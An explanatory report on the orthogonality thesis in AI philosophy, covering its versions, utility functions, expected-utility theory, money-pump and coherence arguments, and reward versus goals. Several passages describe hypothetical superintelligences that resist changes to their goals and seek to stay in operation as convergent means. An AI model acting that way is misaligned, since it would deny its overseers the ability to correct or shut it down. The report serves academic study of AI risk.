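# The Orthogonality Thesis: Utility Functions, Goals and Capability

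## What does the orthogonality thesis claim?

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence that an agent's skill at achieving its goals does not determine what those goals are. On this view, a system could in principle surpass every human at science, strategy and persuasion and still pursue something humans would find worthless, or something they would find admirable. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford University, named the thesis in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. It has since become a standard premise in arguments about the risks of advanced AI, and critics of those arguments often dispute it. Proponents usually express an agent's goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

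### Agents and goals

In this debate, an agent is a system that chooses actions according to their expected results. It need not be conscious or have feelings. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong uses an informal test by which a system has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

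An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. In *Orthogonality*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe two neighbours who learn carpentry, one because he needs a table and the other because he enjoys the work. Carpentry is an instrumental goal for the first neighbour, who would presumably give it up if somebody gave him a table. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Instrumental goals do depend on intelligence, because a better planner finds better means and drops those that do not work.

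The standard example of a strange final goal is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes it as a superintelligence whose only goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible" and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the same passage, Bostrom describes a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, and treats it as equally possible.

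Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use the paperclip maximiser to show which arguments could sway such an agent. They ask readers to imagine that it is about to turn the atoms of their bodies into paperclips but will first hear their objections. If the plan rests on a mathematical error, readers can save themselves by pointing it out. Otherwise, the only argument that could matter is that their survival would eventually lead to more paperclips.

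### Bostrom's statement and its limits

Bostrom's thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...". He means that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, every point on the graph stands for a logically possible agent.

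Bostrom's two sentences make different claims, although he offers them as equivalent. "Freely vary" suggests that one could raise an existing agent's intelligence without changing its goal. The restatement requires only that an agent with each combination of intelligence and goal could exist. Armstrong declines to defend free variation "in any dynamical sense" and treats the thesis as a claim about possible states. This reading is safer, and the arguments for the thesis mostly concern it.

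The thesis also depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He prefers it to "rationality" because some philosophers hold that a fully rational agent must also have reasonable ends. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, the man minds pain as anyone would, but when planning ahead he always prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest discomfort on another day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man could still be intelligent in the instrumental sense because he could plan flawlessly around his preference.

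Bostrom's reason for the narrow definition is that skill at choosing means is what matters for predicting what a system will do. A machine that fails some philosophical standard of reasonableness may still be very powerful. The definition also settles what a critic has to prove. It is no objection to the thesis that a truly wise being would care about the right things. A critic needs to show that an agent without such care would predict or plan worse. Armstrong would rather speak of "efficiency" for the same reason, and keeps "intelligence" only because the word is established. (Bostrom draws some support from David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, but does not rest the thesis on it.)

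Bostrom attaches three qualifications to the thesis. Complex goals take up memory, so a very simple system may be unable to hold one. Having a goal may also require using it to make decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence, so a sentence stored in a file that the program never consults would not count. And an agent that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. The limits on memory and processing rule out complex goals in very simple agents but hardly restrict the highly intelligent agents that people worry about.

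Armstrong says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence in ways that make the combination of goal and intelligence unstable or contradictory. For example, an agent may want to be much less efficient, or to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. It could start with such a goal at any level of intelligence, but it would not stay at that level, and it is hard to see how it would have become intelligent in the first place. Armstrong also gives a mathematical example. Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any sufficiently powerful consistent formal system, a true statement that the system cannot prove. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself, but each gain in intelligence would change the statement it had to prove.

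Other goals are too unwieldy for any agent to use. An agent cannot function on any reasonable scale if a description of its goal fills five planets' worth of material, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. Armstrong therefore defends a restricted thesis: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. Armstrong thinks the thesis loses no generality by covering only high-intelligence agents, because one can always make an agent less intelligent.

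### Three claims under one name

People use "the orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on another.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak orthogonality | For any tractable goal, some possible highly intelligent agent pursues it | A tractable goal that no highly intelligent agent could have |
| Strong orthogonality | Such an agent needs no difficulty or complication beyond that of the goal itself | A tractable goal that an agent can hold only at some cost to its abilities |
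| Likelihood claim | Intelligence tells us little about which goals the agents actually built will have | A reliable link, among agents that people build, between capability and particular goals |

The terms "weak" and "strong" in this sense come from Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki that he edited with others. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He explains the weak form with a story about aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that humans make. People would have no special intellectual trouble estimating how many paperclips a policy would produce and searching for one that produces many. These are factual questions, and answering them takes the same work whether or not anyone is paying. According to the weak thesis, an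 agent could exist that does this work because it wants paperclips.

A goal is "tractable" here if a feasible computation can find actions that achieve it. Yudkowsky's example of an intractable goal is making a certain cryptographic hash (a scrambled numerical fingerprint) of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible, which nobody could do better by being paid. He also rules out contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong does allow an intelligent agent to have an impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic. They differ less than this suggests, because Armstrong is asking whether an agent can have such a goal, while Yudkowsky is asking whether it can pursue the goal effectively.

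Strong orthogonality adds that an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective to have its goal. If every paperclip maximiser needed a blind spot to stop it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and the blind spot made it a worse thinker, weak orthogonality might survive, since a handicapped maximiser could still be highly intelligent. But strong orthogonality would be false, because an agent that made paperclips for pay could outthink one that wanted them. Yudkowsky would also count it against the thesis if an agent found it unusually hard to keep a goal such as paperclips, or to design successors that shared it. Yudkowsky and Soares state something close to the strong form when they write that it is almost never much harder, in principle, to pursue a goal for its own sake than to pursue it as a means.

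Both forms are claims about the whole space of possible designs, and a particular design may allow a much narrower range of goals. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can only have goals about functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to adapt it to pursue large diamonds in the world. This is a reason not to use AIXI-tl to build a diamond-maker, but it doesn't rule out other designs.

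The likelihood claim is different in kind. Weak orthogonality says that for every tractable goal G there is at least one possible agent that is highly intelligent and has G. The likelihood claim concerns probabilities among the agents that people actually build, and one can write it roughly as

P(G | high intelligence) ≈ P(G).

Under the likelihood claim, learning that one of these agents is highly intelligent should barely change one's estimate of the chance that it has goal G. Knowing which agents are possible does not settle these probabilities, because every combination of intelligence and goal might be possible even if nearly all the highly intelligent agents that anyone builds share a handful of goals. The likelihood claim also does not imply that the goals will be bad, since that would require a further premise about how common bad goals are.

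Some proponents keep the claims separate. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares first say what goals a superintelligence could have in principle. They then make a separate claim that, in practice, superintelligences built with current methods can end up with an enormous variety of final goals that researchers can hardly predict or shape. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) also lists as a separate point that artificial superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Claims like these need evidence about how developers make AI systems.

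Miller and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction. Their strong thesis is that in any given environment, more or less any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible. Their weak thesis is that for more or less any pairing, there is some environment that allows it. They draw the distinction because their counterexamples involve agents that rewrite their own goals to deal with powerful rivals. An agent with no rivals would have no such motive, so the counterexamples count against the strong thesis but not the weak one. They also read Bostrom's repeated "more or less" as a sign that he was describing what one should typically expect to be possible, not a law without exceptions. From here on, this report uses "weak" and "strong" in Yudkowsky's sense.

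### The charge of equivocation

About ten years after Bostrom's paper, someone writing as Arepo accused many people of defending the weak thesis and then relying on the likelihood claim. Arepo's essay, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, calls this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone holds an ambitious position but retreats to a modest, easily defended one when challenged. The modest position is that almost any motivation could in theory accompany high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be benign. One ambitious position is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. A more ambitious one is that intelligence and motivation have almost nothing to do with each other, so a well-behaved AI is extremely unlikely.

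Weak orthogonality, the claim that high intelligence can accompany any goal, is a good answer to a sceptic who believes that intelligence guarantees decency. But it gives no reason to treat a machine's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. People can slip into that assumption when they add that only a small fraction of possible goals is compatible with human survival, and conclude that a superintelligence will almost certainly have one of the others. The assumption seems odd, since developers choose their methods with some purpose in mind and would mostly prefer to survive.

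Arepo partly blames the founding papers. In statistics "orthogonal" often means uncorrelated, which is close to the likelihood claim. Armstrong says that for agents humans could build, he will argue for a "still weaker thesis", that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals an agent could have. Arepo thinks Armstrong meant that few combinations are impossible, but that readers will more naturally think he meant that a highly intelligent agent is about as likely to have one set of goals as another. Bostrom also remarks that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This may be true, but it does not follow from the orthogonality thesis, and if anything it describes a pattern in the goals that AI systems are likely to have.

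The evidence that readers are confused is thin. In an informal poll by Arepo, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. When Arepo worded the poll differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. Arepo estimates that between 20% and 80% of people in the effective altruism movement who know the thesis hold the stronger reading.

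In the comments on the essay, a reader Arepo calls Steven replied that the modest claim is the orthogonality thesis, and that experts treat it as one ingredient among several in the case for worrying about AI. Arepo answered that the essay was about non-experts, who decide where to donate and which careers to recommend. Another commenter brought up Yudkowsky's exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, in which Yudkowsky began with orthogonality in arguing that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. Borrowing an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, this commenter wrote that cars could in principle be given any goals too, but that we can infer almost nothing from this about the goals they will have. The analogy is sound as a point about weak orthogonality, but it is less fair to Yudkowsky, whose list also included premises about convergent strategies and rapid gains in capability, and who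 said there were further reasons to expect difficulty.

The charge is therefore much stronger against loose uses of the thesis than against careful statements of it. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* also presents orthogonality as a claim about what is possible "in principle", and lists it as one of three sources of danger.

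Critics and users of the thesis still disagree about how much it claims. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) paraphrases it cautiously, as the claim that training a very intelligent system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks it as "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, which is more than Bostrom asserted. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, defines its target more precisely. Lumpenspace grants "logical orthogonality", the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is a possible mind, but disputes "empirical orthogonality", the claim that realistic training, competition and self-modification would plausibly produce one. Lumpenspace accepts the paperclip maximiser as an illustration that intelligence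 does not guarantee human values, but complains that it also encourages people to assume that a trivial goal would survive prolonged reflection. The "strong" in the essay's title refers to the empirical claim, so its main target is closer to the likelihood claim than to Yudkowsky's strong form.

### What follows from the thesis

The orthogonality thesis does not imply that AI will be hostile. It allows for devoted servants of humanity as well as paperclip maximisers, and even a paperclip maximiser has no wish to hurt anyone. Arguments that AI is dangerous need a second premise, which Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this premise, agents with very different final goals will often have reason to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and keeping their present goals. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe the threat as indifference, in which a machine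 pursues useful means without regard for the people in the way. The second premise also has critics. Arepo (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that people have defined it too vaguely for it to yield real predictions.

Even if the thesis is true, it may still be possible to predict what a superintelligence would do. Bostrom gives three grounds for prediction. Competent designers may succeed in giving the system the goal they intended. A system copied from a human brain may inherit that person's motives. Even if we don't know the system's final goal, we can reason about the means that would serve almost any goal.

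The thesis is also compatible with objective morality. Yudkowsky describes it as a statement about which minds are possible, and says it does not imply that all moralities are equally valid or that there is anything good about paperclips. It does conflict with one view in ethics, that any mind which understands what is right must be motivated to do it.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't guarantee that a goal will be easy to install. Yudkowsky and Soares write that any method of growing AI systems will make some preferences easier to instil than others. Armstrong adds that a team may install a goal exactly as specified and only later realise it wasn't the goal they wanted.

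Yudkowsky discusses the thesis because of two practical propositions, one of which is that it is possible to build a nice AI. This proposition applies weak orthogonality to a benevolent goal, and it depends on that goal being tractable. Yudkowsky's test for tractability is whether a person who would earn a billion dollars by being nice to somebody could explain how to do it. The proposition contradicts the fatalist view that any AI will end up caring only about its own survival, however people build it.

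The other is that people can botch the attempt, and the resulting AI will not then automatically decide to be nice instead. This contradicts the hopeful view that a sufficiently intelligent machine would reflect on a foolish goal and discard it. Strictly, weak orthogonality shows only that a botched AI need not correct itself, so designers cannot count on intelligence alone to make the correction. Whether the systems people build would tend to drift towards better or worse goals as they grew more capable depends on those systems and their training. Armstrong thinks the weak thesis is relevant to designers mainly as a warning that, if they want an AI to have good goals, they will have to work carefully to put them there.

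## How does a utility function represent an agent's goal?

A utility function represents an agent's goal by assigning a number to every possible outcome. The instruction "make paperclips" alone is not enough to choose between plans with uncertain results, such as building a large, risky factory or a small, reliable workshop. With a utility function, the agent can estimate how likely each outcome is under each plan, then calculate which plan has the highest expected utility.

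### The choice rule

Let U(o) stand for the utility of an outcome o, and P(o | a) for the probability that o will happen if the agent takes action a. The expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the possible outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility works out this sum for each available action and picks the action with the largest.

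Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can carry out only one of two projects. A factory would make 1,000 clips with probability 0.7 and otherwise none, while a workshop would make 600 for certain. The right choice depends on how the agent's utility grows with the number of clips.

| Utility function | Factory | Workshop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = number of clips | 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 | 600 | Factory |
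| U = square root of the number of clips | 0.7 × 31.6 ≈ 22.1 | 24.5 | Workshop |

An agent with either function would always take more clips over fewer, and the odds are the same in both rows. The functions differ in how much utility extra clips add when the agent already has many. Under the square root, the first 600 clips add 24.5 units of utility and the next 400 add only about 7. An agent with this function would build the factory only if the chance of success were above about 77%, compared with 60% for an agent that simply counts clips. "Wants paperclips" therefore describes a range of goals that can lead to different choices.

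In this formula, P represents the agent's beliefs and U represents its goal. Defenders of orthogonality rely on this separation, since one can replace U in the formula without changing anything else.

### What the numbers mean

If an agent only ever chose between guaranteed outcomes, any numbers in the right order would represent its preferences, and the two functions in the table would be interchangeable. Choices involving risk also show the relative strength of its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with someone who would rather visit Cardiff than Bangkok, and Bangkok than Amsterdam. The person is asked what chance of Cardiff would make a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If the answer is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

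The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and every new number would equal four times the old one plus one. Such a change never affects a decision. In the paperclip example it turns 700 and 600 into 2,801 and 2,401, and the agent still chooses the factory. A utility function's scale and starting point are therefore arbitrary, but the rest of it is fixed, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. Taking the square root of every utility, however, changes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, so it can change the choice.

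A utility of zero therefore has no special meaning, and we cannot compare utilities across agents without further assumptions. Two people could have identical preferences about the three trips even though one would love to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. Likewise, the fact that a paperclip maximiser's utilities run into the billions does not mean that it wants paperclips more intensely than a person wants to live.

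### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The holiday example relied on the assumption that people value a lottery, meaning any set of outcomes with probabilities attached, at its expected utility. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that this assumption is justified for an agent whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, or axioms.

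| Axiom | Condition on the agent's preferences |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Independence | If B is at least as good as A, this remains true when one mixes each of them with the same chance of some third prize |

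Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function U exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof constructs U by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and the outcome's utility is the chance of getting the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, one can replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent best-or-worst lottery. This leaves a single overall chance of getting the best outcome, which equals the expected utility of the original lottery.

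People often violate these axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised an example in 1953, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 100 tickets. In the first choice, a person can take $2,400 for certain or a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. In the second, the person can take a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 or one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, and in both gambles the other tickets pay nothing. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second.

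No utility function fits both choices. Let U($0) = 0. Preferring the certain money means that U($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U($2,500) + 0.66 × U($2,400), so 0.34 × U($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U($2,500). Preferring the 33 tickets in the other choice means the reverse. Together, these preferences violate the independence axiom, because the two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option the person takes. Yet many philosophers hesitate to call these people irrational. It seems reasonable to dislike even a small risk of leaving with nothing when one could have had $2,400 for sure.

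Some people also doubt continuity. Many say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10. But the same people would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

The axioms don't limit which outcomes an agent ranks highest, so a preference for paperclips can satisfy all four as well as a preference for human happiness can. This supports orthogonality only weakly, because it shows that preferences centred on paperclips can be consistent but doesn't show whether a highly capable agent could hold them.

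### Money pumps

The usual reason for expecting a capable agent to satisfy the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose things it values for nothing. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is a well-known introduction to this argument for people interested in AI. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work, borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland will keep paying for taxis that bring them back to where they started.

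The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets out a fuller case. In 1955 a university dean offers an academic contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige costs only a little salary. But C pays so much more than A that the academic prefers C to A. The dean then exploits this circle:

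1. The academic holds A, prefers C, and pays the dean $20 to swap.
2. The academic now holds C, prefers B, and pays another $20.
3. The academic now holds B, prefers A, and pays another $20.

The academic has the original contract again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the process. Philosophers call such a victim a money pump.

One reply is that the academic should look ahead, which works against a fixed series of three offers. If the academic foresees the final swap back to A, they know that taking B would leave them holding A with less money. They prefer C to that, so they should stop at C.

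Gustafsson answers with a version in which the victim pays at the start. Suppose the academic holds A and knows the dean's whole plan in advance. The dean will first offer to let the academic keep A for a small fee and end the matter there. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B, and if the academic refuses again, to swap A for C. At the last step, the academic would accept C because they prefer it to A. Refusing B would therefore lead to C, and the academic prefers B to C, so they would accept B. Refusing to pay the fee would thus lead to B. The academic prefers A to B by more than the fee, so they pay it, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

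This is a good argument against circular preferences. Proponents have sometimes made the stronger claim that theorems prove any agent without a utility function must follow a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. *There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), examines the theorems cited for this claim and finds that none of them proves it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not mention exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pump arguments are therefore needed to show that agents without such preferences must follow dominated strategies, and those arguments depend on assumptions that one can reject.

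Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. Often, though, they would still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences, even though it may always be able to choose when it has to.

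An agent with this gap in its preferences could lose money through trades. If it holds the egg and a dollar, it might swap them for the album, since it prefers neither, and then swap the album for the egg alone for the same reason, losing a dollar. But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that the agent could follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It would then keep the album, because it has already given up the egg and the dollar, which it prefers to the egg alone. Thornley shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this policy protects it from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. This is also a problem for Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms, because they assume completeness.

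Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether the past should affect an agent's choices. Gustafsson assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still ahead, which rules out a policy of remembering rejected offers. Whether or not this is a sound principle of rationality, it is a weak prediction about machines, since a programmer can easily give a system a memory of what it has turned down.

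In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have utility functions in the strict sense. Philosophers have found sets of plausible ethical principles about populations that together rank possible worlds in a circle, each at least as good as the next, so that no consistent ordering can satisfy them all. Eckersley proposes that a system should treat some of these comparisons as undecided. It has to leave at least two undecided, because transitivity along the rest of the circle would settle a single one. When the system reaches an undecided comparison, it might ask a person, choose at random or do nothing, but Eckersley admits that none of these options is ideal.

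Orthogonality does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. An agent can pursue a final goal single-mindedly while having no view on how some outcomes compare. A utility function is a convenient way to state a goal exactly, but there may be others.

### Functions in the agent and functions fitted to it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two ways to read the expected utility formula. One can treat utilities and probabilities as basic and use them to work out what to prefer, or treat preferences as basic and derive the utilities and probabilities from them. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem belongs to the second approach.

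Armstrong makes a related distinction between prescriptive and descriptive utility functions. A prescriptive function is one that programmers write into an AI and the AI uses to make choices. For example, a planning program might contain a line of code that counts the paperclips in each predicted future. A descriptive function summarizes preferences that the agent has for other reasons, such as a formula that an economist fits to a shopper's purchases after watching the shopper for a year.

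The difference matters when someone wants to change the agent. If a programmer edits the line that counts paperclips so that it counts staples, the planner will start making staples. An economist who edits the formula will only make it a wrong description of the shopper, who will carry on as before.

Armstrong notes that many possible designs, including neural networks and human beings, do not consult a clear, separate utility function. An observer may still be able to fit one to their choices, as researchers have done with language models. But a good fit does not show that the system contains a component that could be removed and replaced. Nor does the theorem, which establishes only that a suitable function exists mathematically.

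### Reward and utility

Many AI systems are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the system's behaviour a score, called a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward is part of the training process, so it is different from a utility function in the prescriptive sense, which is part of how an agent chooses. The trained agent may or may not have high reward as a goal.

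Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) illustrates the distinction with an agent trained to get pizza. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Getting a lot of reward during training doesn't make an agent a reward optimiser, since an agent that simply wanted pizza would get a lot of reward too. Turner argues that training generally won't produce reward optimisers, because reward shapes the habits of thought a system develops, and the system doesn't adopt it as a description of what is good.

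In 2023 Turner added that the argument applies to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which directly adjust a system's tendencies to act, without the system learning a model of its environment to plan with. The writer Gwern disagreed with the general conclusion. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a post requesting proofs or experiments to settle the matter, reports Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some theoretical agents, such as AIXI-tl, clearly do aim at reward because their designers define them that way. Whether a system aims at reward therefore depends on its algorithm, and for many trained systems it is a question for experiment.

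A reward function is often an unreliable statement even of what its designers want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that people mix final and instrumental goals when they specify rewards. For example, a factory owner who believes that well-oiled machines make more paperclips might reward a robot for oiling them. The owner wants the machines oiled only as a means to more paperclips, but the function rewards oiling as an end. A robot that took this function as its goal would keep oiling machines even after someone invented a machine that ran better without oil.

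### The triviality objection

A more basic problem with descriptive utility functions is that one exists for any behaviour. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this to argue that the theorems do not show that advanced AI will pursue goals. To construct such a function, one defines utility over whole histories, meaning complete records of everything that has happened, including the agent's own actions. Any history in which the agent does what it actually does in each situation gets utility 1, and every other history gets 0, so the agent maximises the function perfectly whatever it does.

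A robot that lies on the floor and twitches at random is maximising some utility function, yet nobody would describe it as having a goal. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez lays out the argument that since all behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, maximising a utility function does not imply having a goal. Fernandez considers this argument sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

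The same reasoning can excuse the dean's victim. Perhaps the academic wanted to hold A, then C, then B, then A again, and to pay $60 along the way. Travellers similarly pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home, and nobody thinks the airline has tricked them. Gustafsson blocks this excuse with the principle that one should treat two outcomes as the same if it would be irrational to care about the difference.

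That restriction creates a problem for defenders of orthogonality. Applying it requires a view about which differences it is rational to care about, and Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly to avoid such views. Parfit, for example, describes a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. His preferences are strange but consistent if he may distinguish Tuesday's agony from Wednesday's, and inconsistent if he may not. Defenders of orthogonality want to allow strange goals, so they need another way to exclude trivial ones.

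Trivial utility functions, which are defined so that whatever an agent does maximises them, have to be excluded because they would make the thesis meaningless. If a chess player's goal were whatever function its moves happened to maximise, a beginner who lost every game would perfectly achieve the goal of losing in exactly those ways, and would be as successful as a grandmaster. Every agent would maximise its own function perfectly, and differences in capability would disappear. The orthogonality thesis compares how capable agents are with what they want, so it needs a way to identify an agent's goal that allows the agent to be bad at achieving it.

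Replying to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) argued that the theorems can matter without ruling out any behaviour, if pressure towards coherence makes some behaviour more likely. She also argued that an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent, because coherence depends on whether its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has.

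Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. Someone could claim that the program wanted this exact series of purchases. But suppose the program contains preferences for a gym membership, for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them inconsistently from one comparison to the next. Then it has a reason, by its own standards, to change, and its makers have a reason to fix it. Better-organised rivals may also outcompete it.

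Grace expects repairing inconsistent preferences to make a system more goal-directed. An agent that sometimes pays ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to end up wanting its own past sequence of trades, or something unrelated to the balls. It will want roughly what it wanted before and waste less in getting it.

Grace presents this as a guess and acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make Allais's choices. Her reply also applies only to agents that already have something like preferences. The AI Impacts overview *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from the organisation that published her essay, also accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour. I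 think Shah is right about what the mathematics proves, and that Grace has described a plausible way for systems that already have conflicting goals to become more consistent in pursuing them.

### Restrictions that give the idea content

One way to stop a utility function from fitting any behavior is to limit what it can be about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers a world in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. The agent's values concern only the state at some final time, so it cannot value its own twitches for their own sake.

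Suppose an agent's utility function can depend only on how many paperclips exist at the end. Starting from one workshop, the agent could finish with either 600 or 1,000 clips, and it reliably finishes with 1,000. Starting from another, it has the same two options but reliably finishes with 600. A utility function fits both results only if it gives 600 and 1,000 clips the same value. One therefore also has to exclude utility functions that value every outcome equally, since any behaviour would fit them. With both restrictions, behaviour can count as evidence for or against a proposed goal.

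Limiting utility to final states leaves out things people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise or won a game fairly. It also fails to exclude the twitching robot's function if the final state includes records of how it came about. So whoever proposes a goal has to say, before looking at what the agent does, which features of the world count.

Simplicity is another useful requirement. The twitching robot's utility function lists everything the robot does, so it is as long as the behaviour it is supposed to explain. "More paperclips" is short, and we can use it to predict what an agent will do in situations nobody has observed. If someone blocks the road to the factory, an agent with this goal should look for another road. This is close to the informal test for having a goal that Armstrong illustrated with an ice-cream machine. An agent can pass that test if it keeps trying to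 get round the obstacle, even if it is too incompetent to succeed.

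## Why is the goal said to be independent of capability?

The simplest argument for orthogonality relies on the fact that the formula for expected utility separates an agent's beliefs from its goal. If a programmer replaces only the utility function U and keeps the parts of the agent that predict and plan, the agent should be as capable as before but pursue a different goal.

### Replacing the utility function

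Suppose the agent again has to choose between the risky factory and the reliable workshop, but the workshop now also runs a clinic that treats 50 patients.

| Utility function | Factory | Workshop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = number of clips | 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 | 600 | Factory |
| U = number of patients treated | 0 | 50 | Workshop |

The new function reverses the agent's choice but changes none of its predictions. The agent still gives the factory a 70% chance of success, and it already knew about the patients. It also still chooses by scoring each project and picking the one with the highest score, whatever the score measures.

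The published version of Armstrong's paper calls the thesis "trivially true" of agents with a prescriptive utility function, because programmers could write in any other function instead. The 2012 draft describes the utility function in such an agent as "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module". Most of the paper is about harder cases, such as neural networks, that have no such component. For agents that do have one, the argument supports strong orthogonality as well as weak, since an agent that wants patients treated needs no more parts than an agent with another goal.

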